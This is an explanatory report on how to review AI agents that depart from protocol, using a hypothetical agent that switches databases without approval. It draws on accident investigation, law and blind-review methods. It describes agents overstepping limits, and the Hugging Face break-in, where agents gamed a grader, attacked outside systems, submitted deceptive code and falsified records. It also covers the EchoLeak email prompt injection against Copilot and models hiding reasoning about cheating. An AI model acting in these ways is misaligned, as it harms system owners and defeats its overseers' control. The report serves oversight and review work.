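Hospitals and airlines need staff to report mistakes, but people won't do so if every report leads to punishment. "Just culture" is their attempt to keep reporting safe without excusing everything. In the version the American engineer David Marx popularised in healthcare, managers classify behaviour by the choice a person made, regardless of how badly things turned out.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Usual response | In the failover |
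|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A slip or lapse that nobody chose | Console the person and fix the set-up | The agent means to query the backup and mistypes its name |
| At-risk behaviour | A chosen shortcut whose risk the person doesn't see or wrongly thinks justified | Coach, and remove the incentive | The agent skips the check because earlier switches went well |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | The agent reads that the backup is out of date and switches anyway |

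Critics such as the safety researcher Sidney Dekker object that someone still has to decide which category a case belongs in. The person who draws the line between a shortcut and recklessness is often a manager who set the staffing or tolerated the shortcut for years. The line also depends on how obvious the risk was, and hindsight distorts that judgment. A reviewer who knows about the lost data may sincerely call an action reckless when a colleague who didn't know would have called it a bad habit.

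Consoling or disciplining a model makes little sense, but sorting its behaviour into slips, shortcuts and recklessness is still useful because each needs a different repair. Slips call for a clearer tool, shortcuts for a change of incentives, and recklessness perhaps for withdrawal from the job. Shortcuts are more serious in a model than in a nurse, because a company may run the same model in a thousand places, all with the same habit. Just culture also includes a substitution test of whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. Engineers can check this for an agent by re-running the model.

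### Binding rules and advice

Reviewers also need to know how binding the broken rule was, which may not be clear from its wording. Under the collision regulations, a ship holding its course "may" act once the other ship is plainly not keeping clear, and "shall" act once the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. But Bozzi points out that courts have blamed ships for not acting when they were permitted to, which has turned the permission into something close to a duty.

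Agents' instructions often mix binding rules with preferences without labeling which is which. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has AI judges check the agent's trajectory against them. In one example, an airline customer asked an agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent canceled the right two and received a perfect score on the benchmark, but the tool gave the run 85 out of 100. It flagged four remarks as subjective or too polite, four messages for combining text for the customer with a tool call, and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations.

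The skipped confirmation matters most in practice, since a tool can fail silently. But the confirmation step came from a plan that the checking tool predicted for the task, while the ban on subjective remarks came from the agent's instructions. On the definition used here, the chatty remark was therefore a trivial deviation, and the skipped confirmation was carelessness within the rules. A reviewer who combines both into one score loses that distinction.

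A rule that requires human approval needs separate treatment because it specifies who decides. If a protocol only recommended a method for switching databases, an agent could justify using another method by showing that it was better. If the protocol required human approval, showing this would establish at most that a human should have approved the other method.

### What developers tell their models

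Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other matters to judgement. Claude may dissent by raising concerns, proposing an alternative, asking for more authority or declining to take part, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can cause long delays, Claude should look for a way to put the question to someone, keep its choices reversible and get on with other work. The constitution says that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step, and that it is better to report that a task can't be done as specified than to bypass a safeguard.

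The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by who issued them, with OpenAI's first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. Guidelines rank last and are defaults that context alone can override, so some of the document's contents are explicitly advice. Under the Spec, an agent should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy, limit side effects and check with the user when a serious mistake is possible. The agent should not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality.

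Neither document gives a model anything like the pilot's general power to break rules in an emergency. Both suggest the database agent should slow the writes and keep calling for help. Similarly, the US emergency rule for drones, in eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, gives the power to deviate to the human remote pilot.

### Refusing an order, or exceeding one

Some researchers think machines should disobey more often. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, takes the guide dog as a model. A dog that sees an approaching car will refuse its blind handler's command to cross. Mirsky breaks the skill into five steps. The agent holds a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler wants now, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the agent proposes another route or asks a question, and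 overrides the command only if necessary.

The dog disobeys by standing still. The database agent did something it had no permission to do, and the case for letting a machine refuse does not carry over to that without further argument. A mistaken refusal usually leaves the human free to insist or to do the job some other way, whereas a mistaken switch may leave nothing to recover. (Refusing isn't always harmless, of course. Waiting carries a 70% risk of an outage.)

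Mirsky also includes bolder disobedience, such as a warehouse robot breaking through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. In 2025 Mirsky thought the technology was not yet capable of the deliberation this requires. Agents have since crossed limits set for them, but the break-in at Hugging Face was not the kind of teamwork Mirsky had in mind.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) covers only refusals and when a human may overrule them. It would let users override a refusal based on law or ethics if they accept liability, but not one that protects bystanders, who have no say in the risk. The paper is inconsistent about danger to the user, since its summary allows an override but its discussion of a robot guide dog at a crossing does not. Letting users override a refusal based on law by accepting liability also looks doubtful, because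 illegal acts often harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Their demand for reasons is more useful to a reviewer. They argue that a justification must show why the machine made its decision and why no other decision was possible. For an agent that exceeds its authority, this means explaining why each permitted option would have failed.

### Obedience or judgement

The best argument for strict obedience is that other people rely on it. In a case cited by Bozzi, an American court warned that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if the ship holding course had to guess whether the other would obey. Similarly, engineers can plan repairs on the basis that no agent will switch databases without approval only if agents don't decide for themselves when to make an exception.

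An exception that depends on the agent's own assessment is also only as reliable as that assessment. Victorian judges worried about captains who trusted "their own nerve and skill", and the Claude incidents of 2026 raise a similar worry about agents, because models attacked real systems after discounting evidence that those systems were real. Mirsky adds that people could exploit an agent's capacity for disobedience by persuading it that its safeguards are the instructions it should override.

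The reply is that obeying a rule can cause the harm it exists to prevent. Maritime courts accept this, which is why there is a rule that allows departures. But they allow departures only when following the rules no longer offers protection, so the reply justifies a narrow exception, not a general freedom to improve on the rules.

Those who favour judgement start from the fact that rules are incomplete. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can specify in advance every behaviour to rule out, so an agent must sometimes break a rule to serve its purpose. This is true, but that doesn't mean the agent should fill each gap alone. The same paper proposes that an agent report wrongdoing by its maker through authorised channels, starting with internal compliance staff and going straight to an outside auditor or regulator only in urgent cases. Similarly,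 a database protocol could name a second engineer to call, and then a manager.

On balance, the case for strict obedience is stronger than the case for deviation when the protocol gives the agent a tolerable way to wait for a human to respond. It is much weaker when every permitted option leads to serious harm and the agent can't reach anyone, because allowing a preventable disaster over a missing approval doesn't serve the people who wrote the protocol.

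### Six questions, in order

These standards suggest a series of questions for the reviewer. All but the last concern the time up to the decision point.

1. **Was there a real need?** Serious harm had to be close, and the agent must not have created the danger or ignored earlier chances to avoid it. Chritton's defence failed here.

2. **What did the agent have grounds to believe?** The reviewer uses the facts available to the agent and asks what a competent operator would have concluded from them. A sincere belief without grounds does not count.

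3. **Did it check what it cheaply could?** The directors in *Van Gorkom* lost because they failed to ask a question they had ample time to ask. The less time an agent has, the less checking a reviewer can expect, and a query that takes seconds is nearly always worth making before a step that could destroy data.

4. **Was a permitted option good enough?** Stopping, asking and asking someone else all count as options. "Good enough" is deliberately weaker than "best", because an agent that may break a rule whenever it finds something slightly better is not bound by the rule.

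5. **Was the harm it risked proportionate and reversible?** The action should go no further than the emergency required. Between two actions with similar expected harm, the one that somebody can undo is preferable.

6. **Did it disclose what it did?** The agent should report the deviation promptly, including what it did not check.

A deviation is unjustified if it fails any of the first five questions, so a small risk of harm doesn't justify deviating when the agent had a good permitted option. Disclosure comes after the decision, so a frank report can't make a bad deviation justified, though concealing a justified one is a separate fault. Silence can still be evidence about the earlier questions. In an appeal published by Justia, a judge doubted that a disoriented pilot had faced a real emergency, partly because she had told nobody about it before, during or after the flight.

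### The failover in numbers

In the failover, the need was real and the agent had called for a human. Suppose it also knew the odds given earlier. An option's expected loss is the loss it is certain to cause, plus each possible further harm multiplied by its probability. This is the average loss per night if the same situation occurred on very many nights.

| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
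|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.70 × 100 | 70 |
| Slow incoming writes | 10 + 0.20 × 100 | 30 |
| Check the backup, then switch | 0.05 × 400 | 20 |
| Switch without checking | 0.30 × 400 | 120 |

If the log shows no check, the deviation was clearly unjustified. Switching to the backup without checking it carried four times the expected loss of slowing the writes, and more than doing nothing. The agent skipped an easy check, ignored an adequate permitted option and risked an irreversible loss. The switch would still have been unjustified if the backup had turned out to be current, as it would have on seven such nights in ten.

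If the agent did check, the case is much closer. Let *p* be the probability that the backup is out of date. The expected loss is 400*p* from switching and 30 from slowing the writes, so switching is better only if *p* is below 30/400, or 7.5%. After the check *p* is 5%, so the expected loss from switching is 20, which is 10 less than from slowing the writes.

The remaining risk is the same for both options, since 5% of 400 and 20% of 100 are both 20. The whole margin in favour of switching comes from sparing customers slower writes, which would otherwise be certain. Courts would not accept that reason from a ship's captain, who may not depart from the rules for a manoeuvre that is equally safe and more convenient.

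The margin is also fragile. If there is a 10% chance that the agent misread the check, and the risk is still 30% in that case, then *p* becomes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, and the advantage disappears. It also disappears if the company rates the harm of lost data at 600 instead of 400. Slowing the writes also gives someone more time to answer the call, a benefit the table leaves out.

The calculation so far leaves out the harm of breaking the approval rule itself. The rule catches the agent's misreadings and lets engineers rely on what agents won't do. If that is worth more than 10, the agent should have slowed the writes even after a careful check. It very probably is, so the checked switch was very probably unjustified too, though only by a small margin, and it wasn't reckless like the unchecked one. A fair review would record the two very differently.

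If the agent could not slow the writes, the answer would change. It would have to choose between waiting, with a loss of 70, and switching after a check, with a loss of 20. A company that would still want it to wait values its approval rule at more than 50, and should say so in the protocol before the next incident.

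## Reconstructing what the agent knew when it acted

To judge whether the agent had grounds for its belief and whether it skipped an easy check, the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent knew and could have found out that night. The reviewer already knows that the backup was out of date, but nobody knew that at the time. Accident investigators face the same problem with pilots and ships' crews, and have developed a method for it.

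### Local rationality

The method assumes that people do what makes sense to them at the time, given their knowledge, goals and focus of attention. Safety researchers call this local rationality. The term goes back to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), and *Perspectives on Human Error* (Woods and Cook) describes the limits it refers to. People notice only some of the available data, know only some of what is relevant, recall only some of what they know, and often pursue conflicting goals, so they can act rationally within those limits and still make a mistake.

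Woods and Cook give the example of a run of military air crashes that investigators in 1947 attributed to pilot error. The pilots had the right data in front of them, and others flew the same aircraft safely. But the researchers Fitts and Jones found that the cockpit layout led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong controls, especially when they were busy, so the remedy was to redesign the cockpit.

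The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows why reviewers need to reconstruct what an agent believed. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents taking a hacking test had found a way to derive the answers without solving the tasks. They had concluded from a published paper that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so instead of just submitting the answers, they looked for ways to fool the grader, and that search led to the break-in. OpenAI had no such grader and the answers alone would have earned full marks, so a reviewer who knew only the real set-up would find most of what the agents did senseless.

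Local rationality, the assumption that an action made sense to whoever took it at the time, is less secure for agents than for people. Investigators trust it because pilots do not come to work intending to crash. They cannot assume something equivalent about a model, because its training may have rewarded a habit that serves no sensible goal. The reviewer should look for an account in which the action made sense, but accept that there may not be one.

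Explaining an action doesn't excuse it either. One agent in the break-in reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking them. That reasoning explains why it went ahead and shows that it knew it shouldn't.

### How a known ending distorts the record

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) describes three mistakes investigators make because they know the outcome. Several of its examples come from American Airlines flight 965, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995.

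One mistake is to pick fragments from the record that fit the ending. In the official report, the investigators concluded that the crew had been in a hurry. The captain had asked the first officer to keep the speed up, and about ten minutes later the two agreed in four seconds to land on a different runway, although they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators gathered such remarks from more than half an hour of flying. Each remark had its own reasons, and much happened in between. The investigators themselves used "hurry" to connect a late departure with a crash. This mistake is even easier to make with an agent's log, because the log is searchable. A reviewer who searches the failover log for "backup warning" will find every warning and none of the routine entries around them.

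Investigators also list what people could have done to avoid the accident. Working back from the crash, they find a series of points where the crew made the wrong choice. The crew may not have realized they had a choice to make at any of those points, because the flight seemed to be going to plan. Such a list is useful for designing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why anyone acted as they did.

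The third mistake is to judge people against rules and data that someone found afterwards. After the Cali crash, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew the aircraft was turning left. Dekker replies that data can be physically available without being observable to someone busy with other tasks. Investigators who search the files will also nearly always find a written procedure the crew did not follow, because people depart from procedure on uneventful days too.

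Dekker wants investigators to explain conduct instead of judging it. Someone reviewing a deviation from protocol has to do both, and cannot ignore the rules. But a rule should count against the agent only if the agent had received it or had reason to look for it.

### Dekker's five steps

The reconstruction begins with a timeline, in the plain language of the job, of what people saw, said and did and what the machinery did. Dekker warns against psychological terms at this stage. A term like "loss of situation awareness" can be mistaken for a finding, though it hides the details and nobody can check it. The investigator marks the points where people seem to have realised that things were not as they had thought, where they tried to influence the process, and where the machinery made changes by itself, such as sounding an alarm.

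If the events took many hours, the investigator next divides them into episodes. Any starting point has earlier causes, so choosing one is partly arbitrary, and the investigator should state the choice and give reasons for it.

The third step is to establish how the world looked during each episode. Dekker wants investigators to set readings such as speed or pressure beside the actions, so that a reader can see what each person faced when they acted. Accident reports often leave these readings as graphs in an appendix.

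The investigator's next and hardest task is to work out which of the available data people actually took in. Their goals are a good guide, because people look where their task requires. The investigator asks what was normal at that stage of the job, what colleagues were doing, and whether goals such as punctuality and safety conflicted. People may also have failed to recall something from training when they needed it. Some fall behind because they try to follow every change, while others keep to one interpretation despite growing evidence against it.

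The investigator waits until the fifth step to use general concepts, such as fixation on an early diagnosis, and must link each one to specific entries in the timeline. Other people can then check the reasoning and compare the case with accidents elsewhere. The resulting account is still tentative, and it deserves more confidence the more of the known facts it explains. Dekker uses published investigations to argue for the method, but did not test whether investigators who use it show less hindsight bias.

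### Freezing the record at the decision point

In the failover, the decision point is the command to switch, but in other cases it can come well before the damage. If an agent schedules a job at midnight to switch databases at two, the decision point is midnight. What the agent learns at one o'clock is relevant to the separate question of whether it should have cancelled the job.

The reviewer then keeps the record up to and including the command, and sets aside the system's reply and everything after it. The record should also start before the disk alarm, in case the agent helped cause the emergency.

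Next, the reviewer needs the model's context at that step, meaning all the text it received as input: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. This may differ a great deal from the log. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on long runs the harness may drop old material or replace it with a summary. The full log then contains information that the agent no longer had.

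Suppose the agent read early in the evening that the last copy to the backup had run slowly, and the harness later condensed those hours to "backup configured and running". When the agent switched to the backup, it no longer had the warning. The reviewer should compare each summary with the text it replaced and note any omissions, especially warnings and prohibitions. Agents can also lose memory more abruptly. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that when an agent's container (the sealed environment it ran in) reset, the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, although messages it had posted elsewhere survived.

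A fact can be in the agent's context without affecting what the agent does. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of observation, as when a coding agent overlooks a function the program already has and plans to build a second one. For each important fact, the reviewer should record whether it was in the context and, separately, whether the agent's reasoning or actions show that it used the fact. Only the fact's presence in the context matters for the verdict, because the standard is what a competent operator would have concluded from the available facts. It therefore counts against the agent if it overlooked a plain warning, but hardly at all if it missed one slow copy among thousands of routine lines.

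### What it could have looked up, and which rules it had

The reviewer also lists the checks that were available to the agent. The reviewer should compile this list from the tool descriptions in the context before anyone considers which check would have helped, because Ling's diagnosis experiment showed how clearly the decisive facts stand out once the file is complete. Each entry should state how much time and money the check would have taken, what risk it carried, and whether the tool was working at that moment. In the failover, a query to the backup takes seconds. If the backup was not answering queries that night, the agent did not skip a check, but it did learn that the backup might have a problem.

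Instructions need a separate list that records where each one came from and whether it reached the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions come from several places, including the task, the software around the model and the model's provider. This makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. If the company's approval rule was in a staff handbook that the harness never loaded, the switch still broke the protocol, but the agent did not knowingly break it. In that case, the company should fix the set-up before it blames the model.

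Faulty instructions are common even in tests written by experts. Kirgis and colleagues examined a benchmark of 50 tasks for airline customer-service agents and found faults in 25 of them. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. On average, the 13 models solved 20.8% of the full benchmark's tasks on all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%, so much of the apparent incompetence was due to faults in the test.

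### What the company has to log

None of this is possible unless someone kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers. The other components matter because a filter may have removed a warning before it reached the model. For each tool, they want a record of:

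- the version, and the instructions the agent received for using it
- how the agent got access
- every call, reply and error
- the tool's state before, during and after use.

Anyone who wants to re-run the decision also needs the exact model version, the software around it, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

A 2025 incident shows why such records matter. A flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public accounts whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. A reviewer would judge those two cases very differently.

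Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, by agreement, stored nothing for some approved customers. If a company notices missing data after six weeks, there may be no trajectory left to review. Keeping every log forever would be a privacy problem, since logs are full of personal information. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it after an incident or when an agent has riskier tools, and publishing only redacted versions. Logs from an agent that can switch a company's database should be kept for the longer period.

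### Reading the log

Kirgis and colleagues advise reviewers to decide what they are looking for before they start, because that determines which mistakes they can tolerate. Someone searching thousands of runs for deleted databases should flag every possible case and check each one by hand, since missing a real case could do far more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm. Reviewers should then confirm that the log is complete enough to answer their question. For example, they can't tell whether an agent cheated without seeing its full instructions. An AI judge needs a written rubric, and people should check its labels on logs that weren't used to write that rubric. In the airline study, the judges saw the official answer but not whether the run had passed.

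The reviewer should read the chain of thought with particular care, because it may omit the real reasons for an action or rationalise it. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them to hide it. The reviewer should therefore ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text.

Investigators should treat what the agent wrote as a witness statement and check it against the agent's inputs and actions. For example, if the agent wrote that the backup was current, a tool result should support this. If it then saved a separate copy of the newest data, it acted as though it doubted the backup was current.

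### How later facts get into a case file

Few reviewers will read a whole trajectory. They will usually get a summary from a colleague who already knows what went wrong, and such summaries can reveal the outcome without stating it.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured a similar effect in medicine. Tests of diagnostic AI often describe each patient using notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. The team collected 27,489 emergency admissions from one American centre and prepared different descriptions of the same patients. Four language models read 1,053 of these cases and chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

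| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary that a language model wrote from the later notes | 39.7% |
| Patient history from the discharge notes | 45.3% |

The summaries had already passed a filter meant to reject any that stated the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the remaining diagnostic terms from every version, all the scores fell by a few points, but the gap between the summaries and the triage version stayed at about 14 points. Rewriting the triage version as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style did not explain the gap. In 1,091 other patients from the same collection, the gap was 11.1 points for the summaries and 18.1 for the discharge histories.

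The clues were mostly ordinary descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut. A doctor might have heard about these at the bedside, or an author who knew the diagnosis might have chosen to mention them. Zhu and colleagues can't tell which happened, because the database has no doctors' notes from the time of arrival. They therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, which could be a good deal smaller.

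Still, the study is a reason not to rely on deletion. Deleting "data lost" from a summary of the failover would not make the summary neutral if its author had mentioned the slow copy and left out twenty routine entries. Giving reviewers the original context is safer. If they also need a summary, someone who has seen only the frozen record should write it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues carried out the largest reconstruction of agents' conduct so far after the Hugging Face break-in. They visited OpenAI three times, for six days in all. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow how knowledge spread. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the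 attack, and that agents often recognised they were doing something nobody had intended.

The investigators' first set of transcripts was a poor basis for reconstructing what the agent knew. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favored fragments that fit the known outcome. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

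The larger set had gaps too. It gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them, and most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. Agents had also falsified parts of some records. The investigators could not query the main model, so they could not re-run its decisions. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

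The biggest limitation was that nobody could read so much text in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its accounts also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent they described. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately.

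Seeing events from the agent's point of view makes it easy to take the agent's side, which is the opposite error from hindsight bias. An AI reader told to explain why an action made sense may end up defending it. It should also be told to give the evidence against the agent's view.

The findings on what happened, and roughly when, are therefore stronger than those on motive. According to the AI's labels, 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about or reach the system that scored them, but the investigators had no time to check those labels in detail. The failover involves only one agent on one night, so a person can and should read everything that was in the agent's context when it decided.

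### The decision file

The reconstruction should produce a file that lets a reviewer judge the decision without reopening the full log.

| Part of the file | What it holds | In the failover |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | The step, the time and the exact action | The command to switch to the backup |
| Starting point | Where the account begins, and why | Before the disk began to fill, to show whether the agent caused it |
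| Context | The full text the model received for that step | Includes the disk alarm and the unanswered call |
| Instructions | Each rule, its origin and whether it reached the model | No switch without approval; slowing writes allowed |
| Lost information | What summaries, resets or gaps removed | The slow-copy warning, if a summary dropped it |
| Available checks | Cost, whether the tool worked, whether the agent used it | A query to the backup, taking seconds, with the reply if the agent made it |
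| Options and odds | What the agent could have estimated beforehand | The four options, with their costs and probabilities |
| Stated reasons | The reasoning text, with evidence for and against it | Any claim that the backup was current, and its source |
| Reliability | Who compiled the file, what they knew, which parts an AI read, what is missing or doubtful | The compiler knew about the lost data |

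The file leaves out the result, the incident ticket and anything engineers discovered later. It also leaves out the agent's own report of the switch, because that may reveal the result. All of this goes into a second file. Whoever compiled the first file has usually seen both, so someone else should rate the decision.

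## Rating the decision before seeing the outcome

In a blind review, reviewers rate the decision from a record that stops at the decision point, so the outcome can't sway them. They learn what happened next only after submitting their rating. For the failover, they get the first of the two files, which ends with the command to switch.

### Running a blind review

1. A compiler, who will not rate the case, cuts the record at the decision point and removes anything that gives away the ending.
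2. The compiler mixes the case in with records of other runs, including some that ended well.
3. Each reviewer, working alone, writes down how likely each bad result was under each option, rates the decision on a fixed scale, and cites the log entries behind the rating.
4. The compiler locks these answers.
5. The reviewer reads the second file, which holds the outcome.
6. The reviewer may add a second rating but may not overwrite the first, and must give a reason for each change.

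Some clues to the outcome are obvious, such as a ticket title or a severity level. The hardest one to remove is the fact that a review is under way. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) discusses a proposal to split negligence trials in two, so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about any injury. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduces hindsight bias, partly because jurors can infer from the trial itself that somebody got hurt. Reviewers who receive records only after incidents will likewise infer that something went wrong, however carefully the compiler has edited the records.

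Mixing in other runs removes that clue. If the failover is one of ten records, six of which ended well, the reviewer has no reason to assume a disaster. The company can draw the other records from a random sample of deviations, so that some decisions that ended well only by luck are also reviewed. This takes several times as much work, so it suits serious cases best.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that the backup was out of date at 25% and rates the unchecked switch −2, "wrong on balance". After reading about the lost data, the reviewer wants to change these to 60% and −3. The form keeps both sets of figures, and the reviewer explains the change. A good reason would be that the second file contains a warning the agent had received, which the compiler had mistakenly left out of the first file. The fact that the backup turned out to be out of date isn't a good reason, because the agent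 couldn't have known it.

### Forensic laboratories and clinical trials

Forensic scientists developed a similar order of work. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed it for DNA evidence, which can be ambiguous enough for analysts to see what they expect. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene, documents the interpretation, and only then looks at the suspect's sample. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) describes a version called linear sequential unmasking, which also limits how far the analyst may revise the first interpretation afterwards. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a further safeguard, the evidence line-up, in which the examiner must pick the right reference sample from among decoys. The runs mixed into a blind review serve the same purpose as these decoys.

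The suspect's sample is relevant, and the analyst can't finish without it. But *Biased and Biasing* points out that even relevant information can make people reason backwards. After the FBI wrongly identified a man named Mayfield from a fingerprint, inspectors found circular reasoning in the case, which was one reason its laboratory moved towards a linear order of work. The outcome of an agent's run is also relevant to parts of an incident review, such as deciding what to repair, so the reviewers should see it eventually.

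A later version of the method also sets an order for examining the remaining evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material. For an agent, that suggests reading the instructions and tool results before the chain of thought, which may describe them persuasively but incorrectly.

Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers with a mathematical model by William Thompson. In the model, irrelevant details such as photographs of a murder victim lead examiners to accept weaker matches, which can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model doesn't measure how often this happens. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is still unclear how investigators could apply the method at a crime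 scene. The method is easier to apply to an agent's log, because whoever compiles the material can cut the log at any step.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) explains that in clinical trials, the clinicians who assess how patients are doing often don't know which treatment each patient received, because their expectations could affect the assessment. Blind review of an agent's decision instead hides the result from the reviewer.

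Guerra and colleagues tested AI judges on the same principle. Six judges rated each answer twice, once on its own and once with the comments from other agents that had influenced it. The comments changed the ratings, but in different directions. One judge gave higher ratings when the comments were correct and lower ones when they were wrong, four did the reverse, and one hardly changed on the main set of questions. Averaging the judges' ratings would have hidden much of this. Guerra and colleagues suggest that future judges first rate an answer blind, then report whether the extra material changes their rating.

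### Remedies for people who know the ending

Some remedies take less work than blinding. The best evidence on how well they do comes from ten experiments with 2,043 people, reported in Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*. In the main story, a farmer houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens for them. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other it floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

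The table gives the gap between the two endings as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks gaps that could be due to chance.

| What the readers received | Probability of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending and no remedy | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| A request to estimate the probability before reading the ending | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, and which one came true | 0.29* | 0.12* | 0.48 | 0.44 |
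| An expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.10* | 0.28* | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Two farmers side by side, one lucky and one not | 0.03* | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

In the experiment that Almeida and colleagues later reran on language models, asking people to estimate the probability first helped little, and even that small improvement may be due to chance. The table shows the answers people gave after reading the ending. A blind review has to lock the answers reviewers give before they learn the outcome and use those, because merely asking for them is not enough.

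The expert's figure nearly removed the outcome's effect on judgments of probability, but some of its effect on blame remained. This fits Baron and Hershey's results with stated odds. Kneer and Skoczeń also warn that courts should choose their experts carefully because such a figure has so much influence. In the failover, an engineer who hasn't heard about the lost data could use past records to work out how often the backup had been out of date.

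Describing the ending that didn't happen also helped considerably. Asking people to think of other endings themselves has worked less consistently. Conklin notes that this has reduced hindsight bias in psychology experiments since 1977 but made no difference in a study of practising state judges. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote the alternative out in full, which may be why their method worked. A reviewer who already knows about the lost data could likewise read a second version of the log in which the backup was current and the service recovered.

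A warning had failed when Kamin and Rachlinski's students heard it after the evidence. Conklin tested whether a warning works better before the facts, using two short cases that ended in injury or death. Among 132 people recruited online, the average estimate of how likely the harm had been was 41.9% with the warning and 56.0% without it. But Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing the ending, so the warning may have corrected the bias or may just have persuaded people to give lower numbers. A warning is easy to include, but it can't replace blinding.

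### Asking a language model to forget

No study in this section has tested whether an AI judge rating an agent's decision can read the whole log and ignore the ending when told to. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested similar instructions about race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave two models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither.

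The researchers measured how far each model's answer was from the one it gave when it hadn't seen the outcome. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 logits changes the odds nearly fourfold.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
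| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version with those details removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved individual decisions further from the blind ones, although some reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups. The instruction to pretend not to know moved decisions the furthest. The last row matters most for incident reviews because it shows that adding a clean copy of a record doesn't help much if the original is still in the model's context.

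A fresh session that had never seen the details worked much better. When Christian and Mazor gave the informed model that session's answer, the model mostly adopted it, and the bias for or against particular groups was no longer detectable. When the models had to arrange this themselves, they consulted a fresh copy in at most 35% of cases and often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A person or a separate program should therefore prepare the record.

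The company should also use the blind session's rating directly. In a second experiment, about disputes between a user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 accepted the blind verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model sometimes knowingly sided with the user. Telling the model not to favour the user made it favour the other party, so a judge told not to punish bad luck might become too lenient.

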